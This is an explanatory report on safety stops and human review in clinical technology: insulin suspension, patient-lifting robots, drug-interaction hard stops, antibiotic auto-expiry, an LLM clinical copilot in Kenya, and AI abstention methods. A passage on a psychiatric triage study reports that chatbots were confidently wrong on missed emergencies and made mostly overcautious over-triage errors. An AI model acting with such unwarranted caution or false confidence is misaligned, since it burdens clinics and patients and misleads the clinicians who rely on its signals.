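FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate entry for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin. These controllers can do harm in fewer ways than a full closed loop because they cannot give an overdose by themselves, but they can still cause ketoacidosis if they fail to resume delivery.

In recently cleared systems, manufacturers have put the parts of the loop in different places. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm that runs on the Pod, the small pump worn on the skin, so the calculations do not depend on a phone. Medtronic's predictive suspension software, which the agency cleared in February 2026, has no display of its own. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) and the accompanying summary explain that the pump or a phone app handles its settings and alarms, and that users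 who prefer not to rely on their own phone can get a separate device with the app installed. The Tandem recall gives manufacturers good reason to test what happens to insulin delivery when the phone app malfunctions, as well as when it is absent.

### Robots that lift and turn patients

People have an hour or two to respond when an insulin pump suspends delivery, but they may have only seconds when a robot stops while holding a patient above a bed. If the robot cuts its power, as the simplest industrial stop does, it may drop the patient. If it freezes, the patient hangs in the straps until somebody comes, perhaps with pressure on a wound or difficulty breathing. Lowering the patient slowly is often the best default, but not if a breathing tube has caught on the bed rail.

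*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* expects robots in the near term to perform limited, validated tasks within procedures that a clinician supervises, and says that these must be fail-safe and recoverable. A robot lifting a patient cannot be fail-safe in the strict engineering sense simply by switching off, because nothing else is supporting the patient. It needs enough working motors, brakes and stored power to finish lowering the patient after a fault, so its design must be at least fail-degraded.

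The formula is hard to apply here because nobody knows *p* well enough. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 lifts in testing without dropping anyone. The true rate could still be as high as one drop in a thousand lifts (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, a hospital that performs fifty lifts a day would have a drop about every three weeks. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take around three million lifts without a drop, and any important software change might mean starting again.

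Liu and Liu (2026) offer a way around this, called recoverability-gated entrustment, in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, published in JMIR in November. A robot must first show that it is competent at a task. How much it may then do without approval depends on how well a credible failure would meet their four criteria for recoverability.

Applied to turning a patient in bed, the criteria might work like this:

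- **Detection:** the robot or a nurse notices that an arm is trapped before the turn continues. A patient who is sedated cannot call out, so force sensors or a person at the bedside would have to do this.
- **Interruption:** the robot can stop at any point in the turn and hold the patient steadily. If one part of the movement has no safe stopping point, the robot should check everything before it begins that part.
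- **Reversal:** the robot can return the patient to the starting position, or staff can make up for what went wrong. They can replace a dislodged drip, for instance, but they cannot undo a fracture.
- **Boundedness:** limits on force, speed and height keep the worst outcome small even if the other protections fail.

The last of these works by reducing *L*, which designers can often work out from the machine's mechanics. They do not need millions of lifts to show that an arm limited to a certain force cannot break a healthy bone. This seems the strongest argument for the proposal, because the proof of safety then depends on a limit that engineers can test rather than a probability that nobody can measure.

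Liu and Liu also want human control placed where it can affect the outcome. A nurse at a desk down the corridor may have a stop button and a video feed, but cannot react in time if a patient slips in half a second. Counting that nurse as a safeguard would let the robot act on the assumption that someone could intervene when no one could. For the same reason, they propose examining perception, decision and action together, since a camera that recognises a trapped arm is of no use if the motors take too long to respond.

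The main objection is that refusing a robot can also cause harm. Patients who cannot move need turning to prevent pressure sores, and nurses who lift by hand injure their backs. If a ward has too few staff, a robot that fails one of the four criteria might still do less harm than leaving patients unturned. A strict gate would exclude that robot, while the formula would at least compare the two harms. Liu and Liu accept a similar point about software agents when they say hospitals should judge restrictions against realistic alternatives. For robots, that could mean letting the machine lift while a nurse controls each movement.

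The proposal has not yet been tested, and Liu and Liu describe it as a conceptual framework that needs empirical validation. A useful trial would compare wards that authorise robots by the four criteria with wards that rely on competence tests alone. It would have to count pressure sores and staff injuries as well as falls, because otherwise criteria that prevented every fall by excluding every robot would look successful.

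## What happens when software interrupts a clinician?

Most hospital software that checks for prescribing mistakes works by interrupting a person, usually a doctor typing an order, who then decides on the treatment. A warning helps only if the doctor reads it and changes something. A block is harder to ignore, but it can hold up a doctor who has a good reason to go ahead. One randomized trial tested a near-total block on a pair of drugs at two Philadelphia hospitals, and another tested colour-coded AI warnings in Kenyan clinics.

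### Blocking a dangerous pair of drugs

Patients who take warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic also sold as Bactrim, are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions" known to matter, in an account published by Penn Medicine. Pharmacists at the university's hospital already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians continued, so Strom's team changed the ordering software to block the second drug.

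Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the block in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. A pop-up window said that the order could not go through and gave instructions that depended on which drug the clinician ordered second. A clinician ordering warfarin had to discontinue the antibiotic first. A clinician who urgently needed to order the antibiotic had to phone the inpatient pharmacy and ask how to place the order. The one shortcut was to enter in the window that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Nobody had to approve this, and clinicians used it for only seven alerts. Penn Medicine calls the design a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could certify the need themselves, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

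The trial began in August 2006. The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the block and 986 to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned. For the second group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not display it. Clinicians placed 8,826 orders for the two drugs, which triggered 194 alerts in the first group and 148 silent ones in the second. The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. By that measure, 57.2% of the displayed alerts and 13.5% of the silent ones were successes.

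The ten-minute measure probably overstates the benefit of the block. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after an order and persuaded the clinician to cancel it, the cancellation did not count as a success for the control group. The measure also counted it as a success when a clinician met the block and gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

The university's ethics board had questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it seemed obvious that the block would work and half the clinicians would not get it. It eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check monthly for unintended effects. The researchers found four patients in the block group whose treatment had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got the appropriate preventive course. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The board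 judged this serious enough to end the trial early. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, and Strom and Schinnar found no infection or clot in their records that the delays could have caused.

Strom and Schinnar do not trace the delays step by step, but the alert's design suggests how they arose. Once an order was blocked, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or remember to come back later to revive it. Until then, the patient by default did not get the drug. A clinician ordering warfarin also could not indicate in the alert window that the patient needed both drugs. As with the insulin drip that nobody restarted, the hospital had a procedure for resuming treatment but nothing to ensure that it was followed.

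It is hard to say whether the board was right. If clinicians facing the block had responded like the control group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded. In fact, 111 did, so the block changed the outcome of roughly 85 alerts. But the alerts involved only 52 patients, and four of them had treatment delayed or missed. Nobody counted the bleeds that the block prevented, so the board had to weigh those delays without a measure of the benefit. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs.

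The share of successes also declined steadily after peaking in the first three months, although the two groups still differed at the end. After the trial, the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, and the combination was justified for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV.

### Warnings that clinicians click past

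Clinicians dismiss most softer warnings. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. The kind of alert probably explains some of this variation. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides at one American institution over three years. Almost all overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs and allergies were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's age or kidney function were inappropriate. A hospital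 that tracked only its total override rate could not tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, and the reasons clinicians enter don't help much. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that one of the most common reasons was "Will monitor", which a clinician could enter because they plan to monitor the patient or just to close the alert quickly.

Most of these warnings concern harm that never happens. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, a study of five Australian hospitals, pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which only 200 harmed the patient. Software that warned about every potential interaction would therefore raise about 185 alerts about harmless interactions for every alert about a harmful one, compared with ten false stops for every true one from the single sensor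 on a factory machine. Some of the 185 were presumably harmless because staff were already watching the patient, but a warning would have added little in those cases either.

Two of the five hospitals introduced electronic records with interaction alerts, and three introduced them without. Melissa Baysari of the University of Sydney, whose team ran the study, told Australian Pharmacist that the alerts reduced neither clinically relevant interactions nor harm (*Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*). Her team had struggled to find hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked. Penn's ethics board had made a similar assumption. Baysari also thinks adding more alerts unfairly shifts responsibility to clinicians, who must work out which ones matter and take the blame if they miss one.

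Reviews of the research look more favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reports that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but the weaker study designs produced the better results. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 before-and-after studies, but in only 8 of the 13 randomized trials. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. The Penn trial is among the eight successful randomized trials because the block did change prescribing.

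In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, accepting only studies with a control group. They found eight, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing. The odds of the adverse interactions the alerts were meant to prevent were 14% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. There is therefore fair evidence that interaction alerts affect what clinicians order, but very little evidence that they make patients safer.

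Showing fewer alerts seems to help. A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested software that warned only about the most dangerous drug combinations. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, published by AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders. Bell and colleagues, who include the trial in their review, list a shorter stay in intensive care among its benefits. Rarity may matter even more for hard stops. TechTarget quotes a review of hard stops in which one study attributed clinicians' acceptance to how seldom the alerts appeared. At Penn, fewer than 4% of the orders for the two drugs set off an alert, whether or not it was shown.

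### Antibiotic orders that end by themselves

Software can also interrupt a treatment by letting the order expire. Doctors often leave patients on antibiotics for longer than necessary, which encourages resistant bacteria. In 2018 two hospitals on the Central Coast of New South Wales, Australia, introduced electronic prescribing in which antibiotic orders ended after five days by default. The hospitals called this a "hardstop", but a prescriber could continue treatment without anyone else's approval, either by placing a new order or by switching off the end date from the start.

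*"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 patients treated before the change with 100 treated after it. All had pneumonia or an infected flare-up of chronic lung disease. Treatment was about two days shorter on average after the change. Drug-days, which count two antibiotics on the same day as two, fell by about three per patient.

The end date took effect for 34 of the 100 later patients. What followed was mostly the review that the hospitals had wanted:

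| What happened when the order ended | Patients |
|---|---|
| The team deliberately stopped the antibiotic | 12 |
| The team switched from a drip to tablets | 10 |
| The team continued the antibiotic | 10 |
| The patient missed doses or lost the treatment by accident | 2 |

One of the last two patients missed 24 hours of treatment and the other missed 48. Contributing causes included thin weekend staffing and a computer outage that forced staff back to paper charts. Neither patient had a documented complication. Two in 34 is close to the rate at Penn, where the block disrupted treatment for four of 52 patients, although both counts are too small for a precise comparison. In both hospital systems, patients went without the drug unless a busy person noticed. Galimam and colleagues suggest an automatic reminder before an order ends, particularly at weekends.

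The end date probably produced only part of the reduction in antibiotic use. A fall of three drug-days per patient is about 300 drug-days across 100 patients. If it came entirely from the 22 patients whose treatment the team deliberately changed, each would have had to receive nearly 14 fewer drug-days, as many as an average patient received in total before the change. Some doctors may have reviewed treatment earlier because they knew the end date was coming. But the hospitals introduced electronic prescribing at the same time, and the later group had half as many patients who needed intensive care. Galimam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the end date from that of the new prescribing system.

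### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

A drug-interaction alert can follow a fixed rule, but a language model can comment on almost anything in a patient's notes, so its designers have to decide much more carefully when it should interrupt. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and see patients on their own. Its AI Consult tool sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications.

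In the AI copilot used at Penda Health, a green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell is an alert that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up is a soft stop, because the clinician must read and acknowledge it but can then continue. *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The tool flagged that the diagnosis did not mention the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia.

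*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that failed while Penda was working out when and how often to interrupt clinicians. An earlier version waited for the clinician to ask for advice, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. At first, the tool also raised too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history. Penda relaxed that threshold but still gave a red alert when vital signs were missing. Penda added the green tick late in the process because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, and checks that found nothing still caused delays.

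From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked at Penda or OpenAI.

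The warnings did little until Penda persuaded clinicians to use them. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. At the start this was 35% to 40% in both groups, although clinicians in the control group could not see the alerts. Penda then fixed technical delays, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. In the first month, when there was no coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance.

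Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red for at least one part of the notes fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. By contrast, the effect in the Penn result faded after three months. The coaching probably helped, and the main period lasted only seven weeks, which was too short to show whether the effect would fade later.

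The colours were informative but far from reliable. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's final colour for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion. Even so, a clinician who took green to mean that the treatment was correct would be trusting it too much.

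The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). Korom and colleagues found that the extra time came mostly in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the advice. When the waiting room is full, these longer visits make other patients wait longer.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Reviewers found no case in which its advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died during the first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but at that stage red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool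 had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see.

### A trial that counted patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. *Nature Medicine* published the paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, on 26 June 2026, according to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre.

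The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with a substantial benefit or a slight harm.

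A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice altogether in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it, and the panel evidently often considered following only part of the advice inadequate.

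Penda's red alerts were probably too common to make into hard stops. In the 2025 study, the tool's first response was red for some part of the notes in nearly half of visits without visible alerts. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so requiring a second person to approve each exception would create hundreds of calls daily in clinics that rarely have a specialist to ask. Hard stops would also enforce the 4% of alerts that gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. Even the Penn block, which covered one well-understood combination, disrupted the treatment of four patients. A better candidate at Penda might be a very short list of dangers, such as dangerously low oxygen in an infant, with a senior clinician on call to answer at once, but nobody has tested this.

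### Why the raw and adjusted results point different ways

Two reports of the trial give different impressions of its result. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw treatment failure rates, which were slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the adjusted odds ratio as a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which was not statistically significant.

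The likely explanation is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. This can happen because the researchers assigned clinicians, not patients, to the groups, and some clinicians see many more patients than others. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the tool was common, perhaps because their patients are sicker, that difference between clinics makes the tool look worse in the raw comparison.

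An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 failures in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 33 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 failures in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing like with like as far as possible. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, so a few with many patients and many failures do not dominate the result.

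In the real trial, the estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the agreement between clinics is weaker support than it seems. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect, though with only 196 failures in total, chance could account for the whole difference.

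### Why fewer errors need not mean healthier patients

The clinicians with the tool did write better notes. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on patients. Its designers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for a pop-up window. By a rough calculation on similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take around 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as the trial enrolled.

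Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The paper puts the number at more than 100,000 for rarer events such as hospital admission and death. The trial recorded 14 of these events with the tool and 17 without, far too few to support a conclusion about safety or benefit.

Most errors in primary care also do no visible damage within two weeks. The 2025 figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet among patients who answered a follow-up call, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it. That difference is well within chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. A patient with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic has received poor treatment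 but will nearly always recover. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's account that many conditions seen in primary care get better by themselves.

What patients do after a visit may even give a misleading picture of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A likely reason is that some patients expect medicine and go to another clinic or pharmacy if they don't get it. A tool that discouraged unnecessary prescriptions could therefore appear to make more patients dissatisfied.

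Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. It reads what the clinician types and prompts for missing information, and the physicians who graded the visits read the same notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would score higher just by writing it down. The trial's more specific measures give this some support, since they showed no difference in correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria treatment, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. But several of these comparisons involved few patients, so they cannot rule out a real improvement.

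Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the cold would probably have cleared up, and whoever phoned two weeks later might well have recorded a successful treatment.

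OpenAI's newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but better advice alone may not help much. The panel already found 92% of the red-alert advice acceptable, and clinicians followed only a fifth of it in full. In 2025, coaching halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, without a change of model.

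## Can an AI system tell when it should stop and ask?

A hospital that wants to hold only some of an AI system's outputs needs a pause condition that picks out the ones most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm. Designers of software that handles repeat warfarin prescriptions can choose from five main kinds of pause condition.

| Trigger | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The patient is pregnant, takes a listed drug or has an overdue blood test | Dangers that someone listed in advance, however confident the model is | Dangers nobody listed, and facts that never reached the record |
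| Low confidence | The model gives its proposed dose a 60% chance of being right | Cases the model finds ambiguous | Confident errors |
| Unfamiliar input | The patient is 12 and the training data came from adults | Kinds of patient or data that were rare in training | Errors on ordinary-looking cases |
| Disagreement | Two models propose different doses | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors they share |
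| Too little evidence | Nothing in the record explains a sudden change in the last result | Gaps in the record, including ones no rule mentions | Complete records that contain a mistake or point to the wrong conclusion |

Fixed rules work like the trip on a reactor, and a hospital can test them with a few made-up records. But they can stop too often, as when a drug interaction rule about a common combination blocks many harmless orders. A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually measures how far a new case lies from the training data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places this check at the start of an agent's work and suggests asking for human confirmation later if confidence drops. However, an unfamiliar case doesn't always lead to an error, and it is hard to define "unfamiliar" for a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

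### What abstention does to the error rate

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If the hospital instead sends the 200 cases with the lowest confidence to a clinician, and those include 35 of the errors, the system handles the remaining 800 with 15 errors, or 1.9%. Sending 200 random cases would remove only about 10 errors and leave about 40 in 800, which is still 5%, so the improvement comes entirely from the system tending to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong.

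The 1.9% covers only the cases the system handled alone. If the clinician corrects 60% of the wrong outputs, the starting value in the earlier formula, 14 of the 35 errors remain after review. Together with the system's unreviewed errors, that makes 29 wrong answers among the 1,000 patients, or 2.9%.

Poor calibration does no harm here if it leaves the order of the cases correct. A model might state 99% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, and 95% when it is right 70% of the time. Both numbers are too high, but the same 200 cases still go to review. If the hospital instead held every case with a stated confidence below 90%, it would hold none of these.

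Calibration that is worse for one group of patients does more damage because it changes the order in which cases are ranked for review. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have kidney failure, which was rare in the training data, and the error rate is 5% in both groups. If confidence works equally well for everyone, a fifth of each group goes to review. But if the model is overconfident about patients with kidney failure, the 200 least confident cases might include only 10 of them, with one of that group's 10 errors. The other 190 cases would come from the larger group and include 30 of its 40 errors.

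| Errors left in the cases not reviewed | Other patients | Kidney failure | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence works equally well | 12 in 640 (1.9%) | 3 in 160 (1.9%) | 15 in 800 (1.9%) |
| Overconfident about kidney failure | 10 in 610 (1.6%) | 9 in 190 (4.7%) | 19 in 800 (2.4%) |

The overall error rate rises only from 1.9% to 2.4%, which a hospital could easily miss. But patients with kidney failure have almost the same error rate as they would without review, while the other patients are slightly better off because they get more of the clinician's time. A separate threshold for each group would help. To set these thresholds, the hospital has to know which groups to examine and needs data on far more than ten errors.

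### Learning to defer

Sending the least confident cases to a clinician assumes that the clinician will do better on them. Learning to defer is a training method that drops this assumption. The system learns from past cases for which it has the model's answer, the clinician's answer and the correct one. For a new case, it estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and hands the case over only if

P(clinician wrong) + cost of asking < P(model wrong)

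The burden of asking includes the delay and the clinician's time, measured on the same scale as errors. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the burden of asking is equivalent to 5 percentage points of added error. If clinicians get 10% of such cases wrong, the system should ask. If they get 35% wrong, it should keep the case despite its low confidence, or look for more evidence.

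The method needs records of what clinicians decided without the AI, and these become scarce once everyone uses it. Its estimates also go out of date when staff change or when the queue gets so long that reviewers rush. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues found that deferral moves errors elsewhere rather than removing them.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

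Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a hospital knows the diagnoses of 99 past patients. For each patient, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1, so a high number means a poor prediction. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers, which might be 0.7. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%.

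If the model gives pneumonia 85%, the set contains only pneumonia and the system can go ahead. If it gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 35% and a blood clot 10%, the set contains both pneumonia and heart failure, so the system asks a clinician.

The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets and therefore more requests for help.

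Exchangeability fails when the old patients no longer represent the new ones, for example because a new virus arrives, or the hospital opens a children's ward or replaces a scanner. The 90% guarantee then no longer holds. The method does not detect this, so someone has to keep checking the sets against later diagnoses.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of one group of 800 patients and 70% of another 200, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee also covers all patients, whereas a hospital mainly wants to know how often the system is right about the patients it handles alone. Suppose half the patients get a single diagnosis, and the larger sets for the other half always contain the right one. Then as many as 20% of the single diagnoses could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

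### How well confidence works in medical models

Tang and Chen conclude from recent studies that a medical model's confidence carries little information about whether it is right. This holds both for confidence stated in words and for the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. They attribute the problem to the later stages of training, which make models more accurate but also overconfident. They also cite two 2026 studies, by Cocchieri and colleagues and by Machcha and colleagues, as showing that abstention is "close to orthogonal to accuracy". A model that answers more medical questions correctly is therefore not necessarily better at declining the ones it would get wrong.

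Poor calibration may come partly from how models give their answers. Tang and Chen trained two versions of the same medical image model, one that writes its answer as text and one that assigns a probability to each option in a list. They tested both on tasks such as classifying tissue and finding abnormalities on chest X-rays. On three of the four kinds of task, the error in the probabilities was 9 to 126 times lower for the version with options, and accuracy was similar. The text version did better at counting blood cells. The version with options also got more training signals from each image, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Tang and Chen say their results are not evidence that the model is ready for clinical use.

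Chatbots did badly on a more direct test of whether confidence can identify missed emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 fictional cases with the help of language models and gave each one to 15 chatbots. The chatbots chose one of four urgency levels and rated their confidence, which they put as high 95.6% of the time.

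The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Confidence was high in all 23, so holding back low-confidence answers would have caught none of them. The explanations often mentioned that the person was deteriorating severely, but justified waiting on the grounds that there was no suicidal intent, violence or other classic sign of an emergency.

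Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent, so missed emergencies were a small part of the errors. Some of these overcautious answers reflect disagreement about the right level of urgency, since two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average. But if every overcautious answer led to an appointment, clinics would see many people who could have waited.

### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

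In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) reported a check of the record instead of the answer. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. In their main experiments, the model took a history, ordered examinations and tests, and proposed a diagnosis in simulated consultations based on patient records.

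Before the diagnosis goes out, the software runs the same model again with only the history, the examination findings and the results of tests and scans. The model rates this information on five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The software takes the probability of each level, corrects for any level the model tends to favour regardless of the case, and calculates an average score between 0 and 1. It hides the proposed diagnosis and the reasoning from the model so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't raise the score.

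The main test used 551 cases from MIRA-v2, a benchmark covering seven common acute conditions. The model diagnosed 84% of the cases correctly. Qiu and colleagues then ranked the cases by several signals and accepted the top half without review.

| Signal used to rank the cases | Accepted diagnoses that were right | Consultations needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the diagnosis | 89.8% | 1 |
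| Agreement among five separate runs | 98.9% | 5 |
| Sufficiency of the evidence | 98.9% | 1 |

The sufficiency score left three wrong diagnoses among about 276 accepted cases and sent the other 85 to review. Asking the model directly for the probability that its diagnosis was right worked less well because the model answered 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, and so many ties left no clear way to choose the top half.

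The method did less well on 599 patients with abdominal pain, whose four possible conditions have similar symptoms. When half the cases were accepted, 96.7% of the accepted diagnoses were right, compared with 99.0% when cases were ranked by the agreement of five runs. Before the system goes into use, Qiu and colleagues require a check on local cases that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are right, with some statistical margin for error. If the sufficiency score fails this check, the hospital can try ranking by the agreement of five runs. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician. The protocol sent every case to clinicians on VivaBench, a benchmark of 274 cases from many specialties where the model got only 48% right, and on liver cancer records without imaging.

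The protocol includes the option of never letting the system act alone. This is a strength, because a ranking always produces a top half, even when that half is unsafe. The check can still miss wrong diagnoses of unusual diseases. Qiu and colleagues found that atypical tumours could produce high sufficiency scores and the same wrong diagnosis on every run. The small model marked its own diagnoses against the reference answers, although a separate model agreed with its marks in over 99% of the main test. One of the two lead researchers works for Mindray, a medical device company. No patient's care depended on the results, and clinicians would still have had to review half of the cases.

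### Separate conditions or one trust score

A system with several triggers also needs a rule for combining them. A common rule is to pause when the weighted sum of the warnings reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that high-risk systems should instead use separate pass-or-fail conditions, called gates. The system may act only if it passes every gate that applies, and an unknown result counts as a failure.

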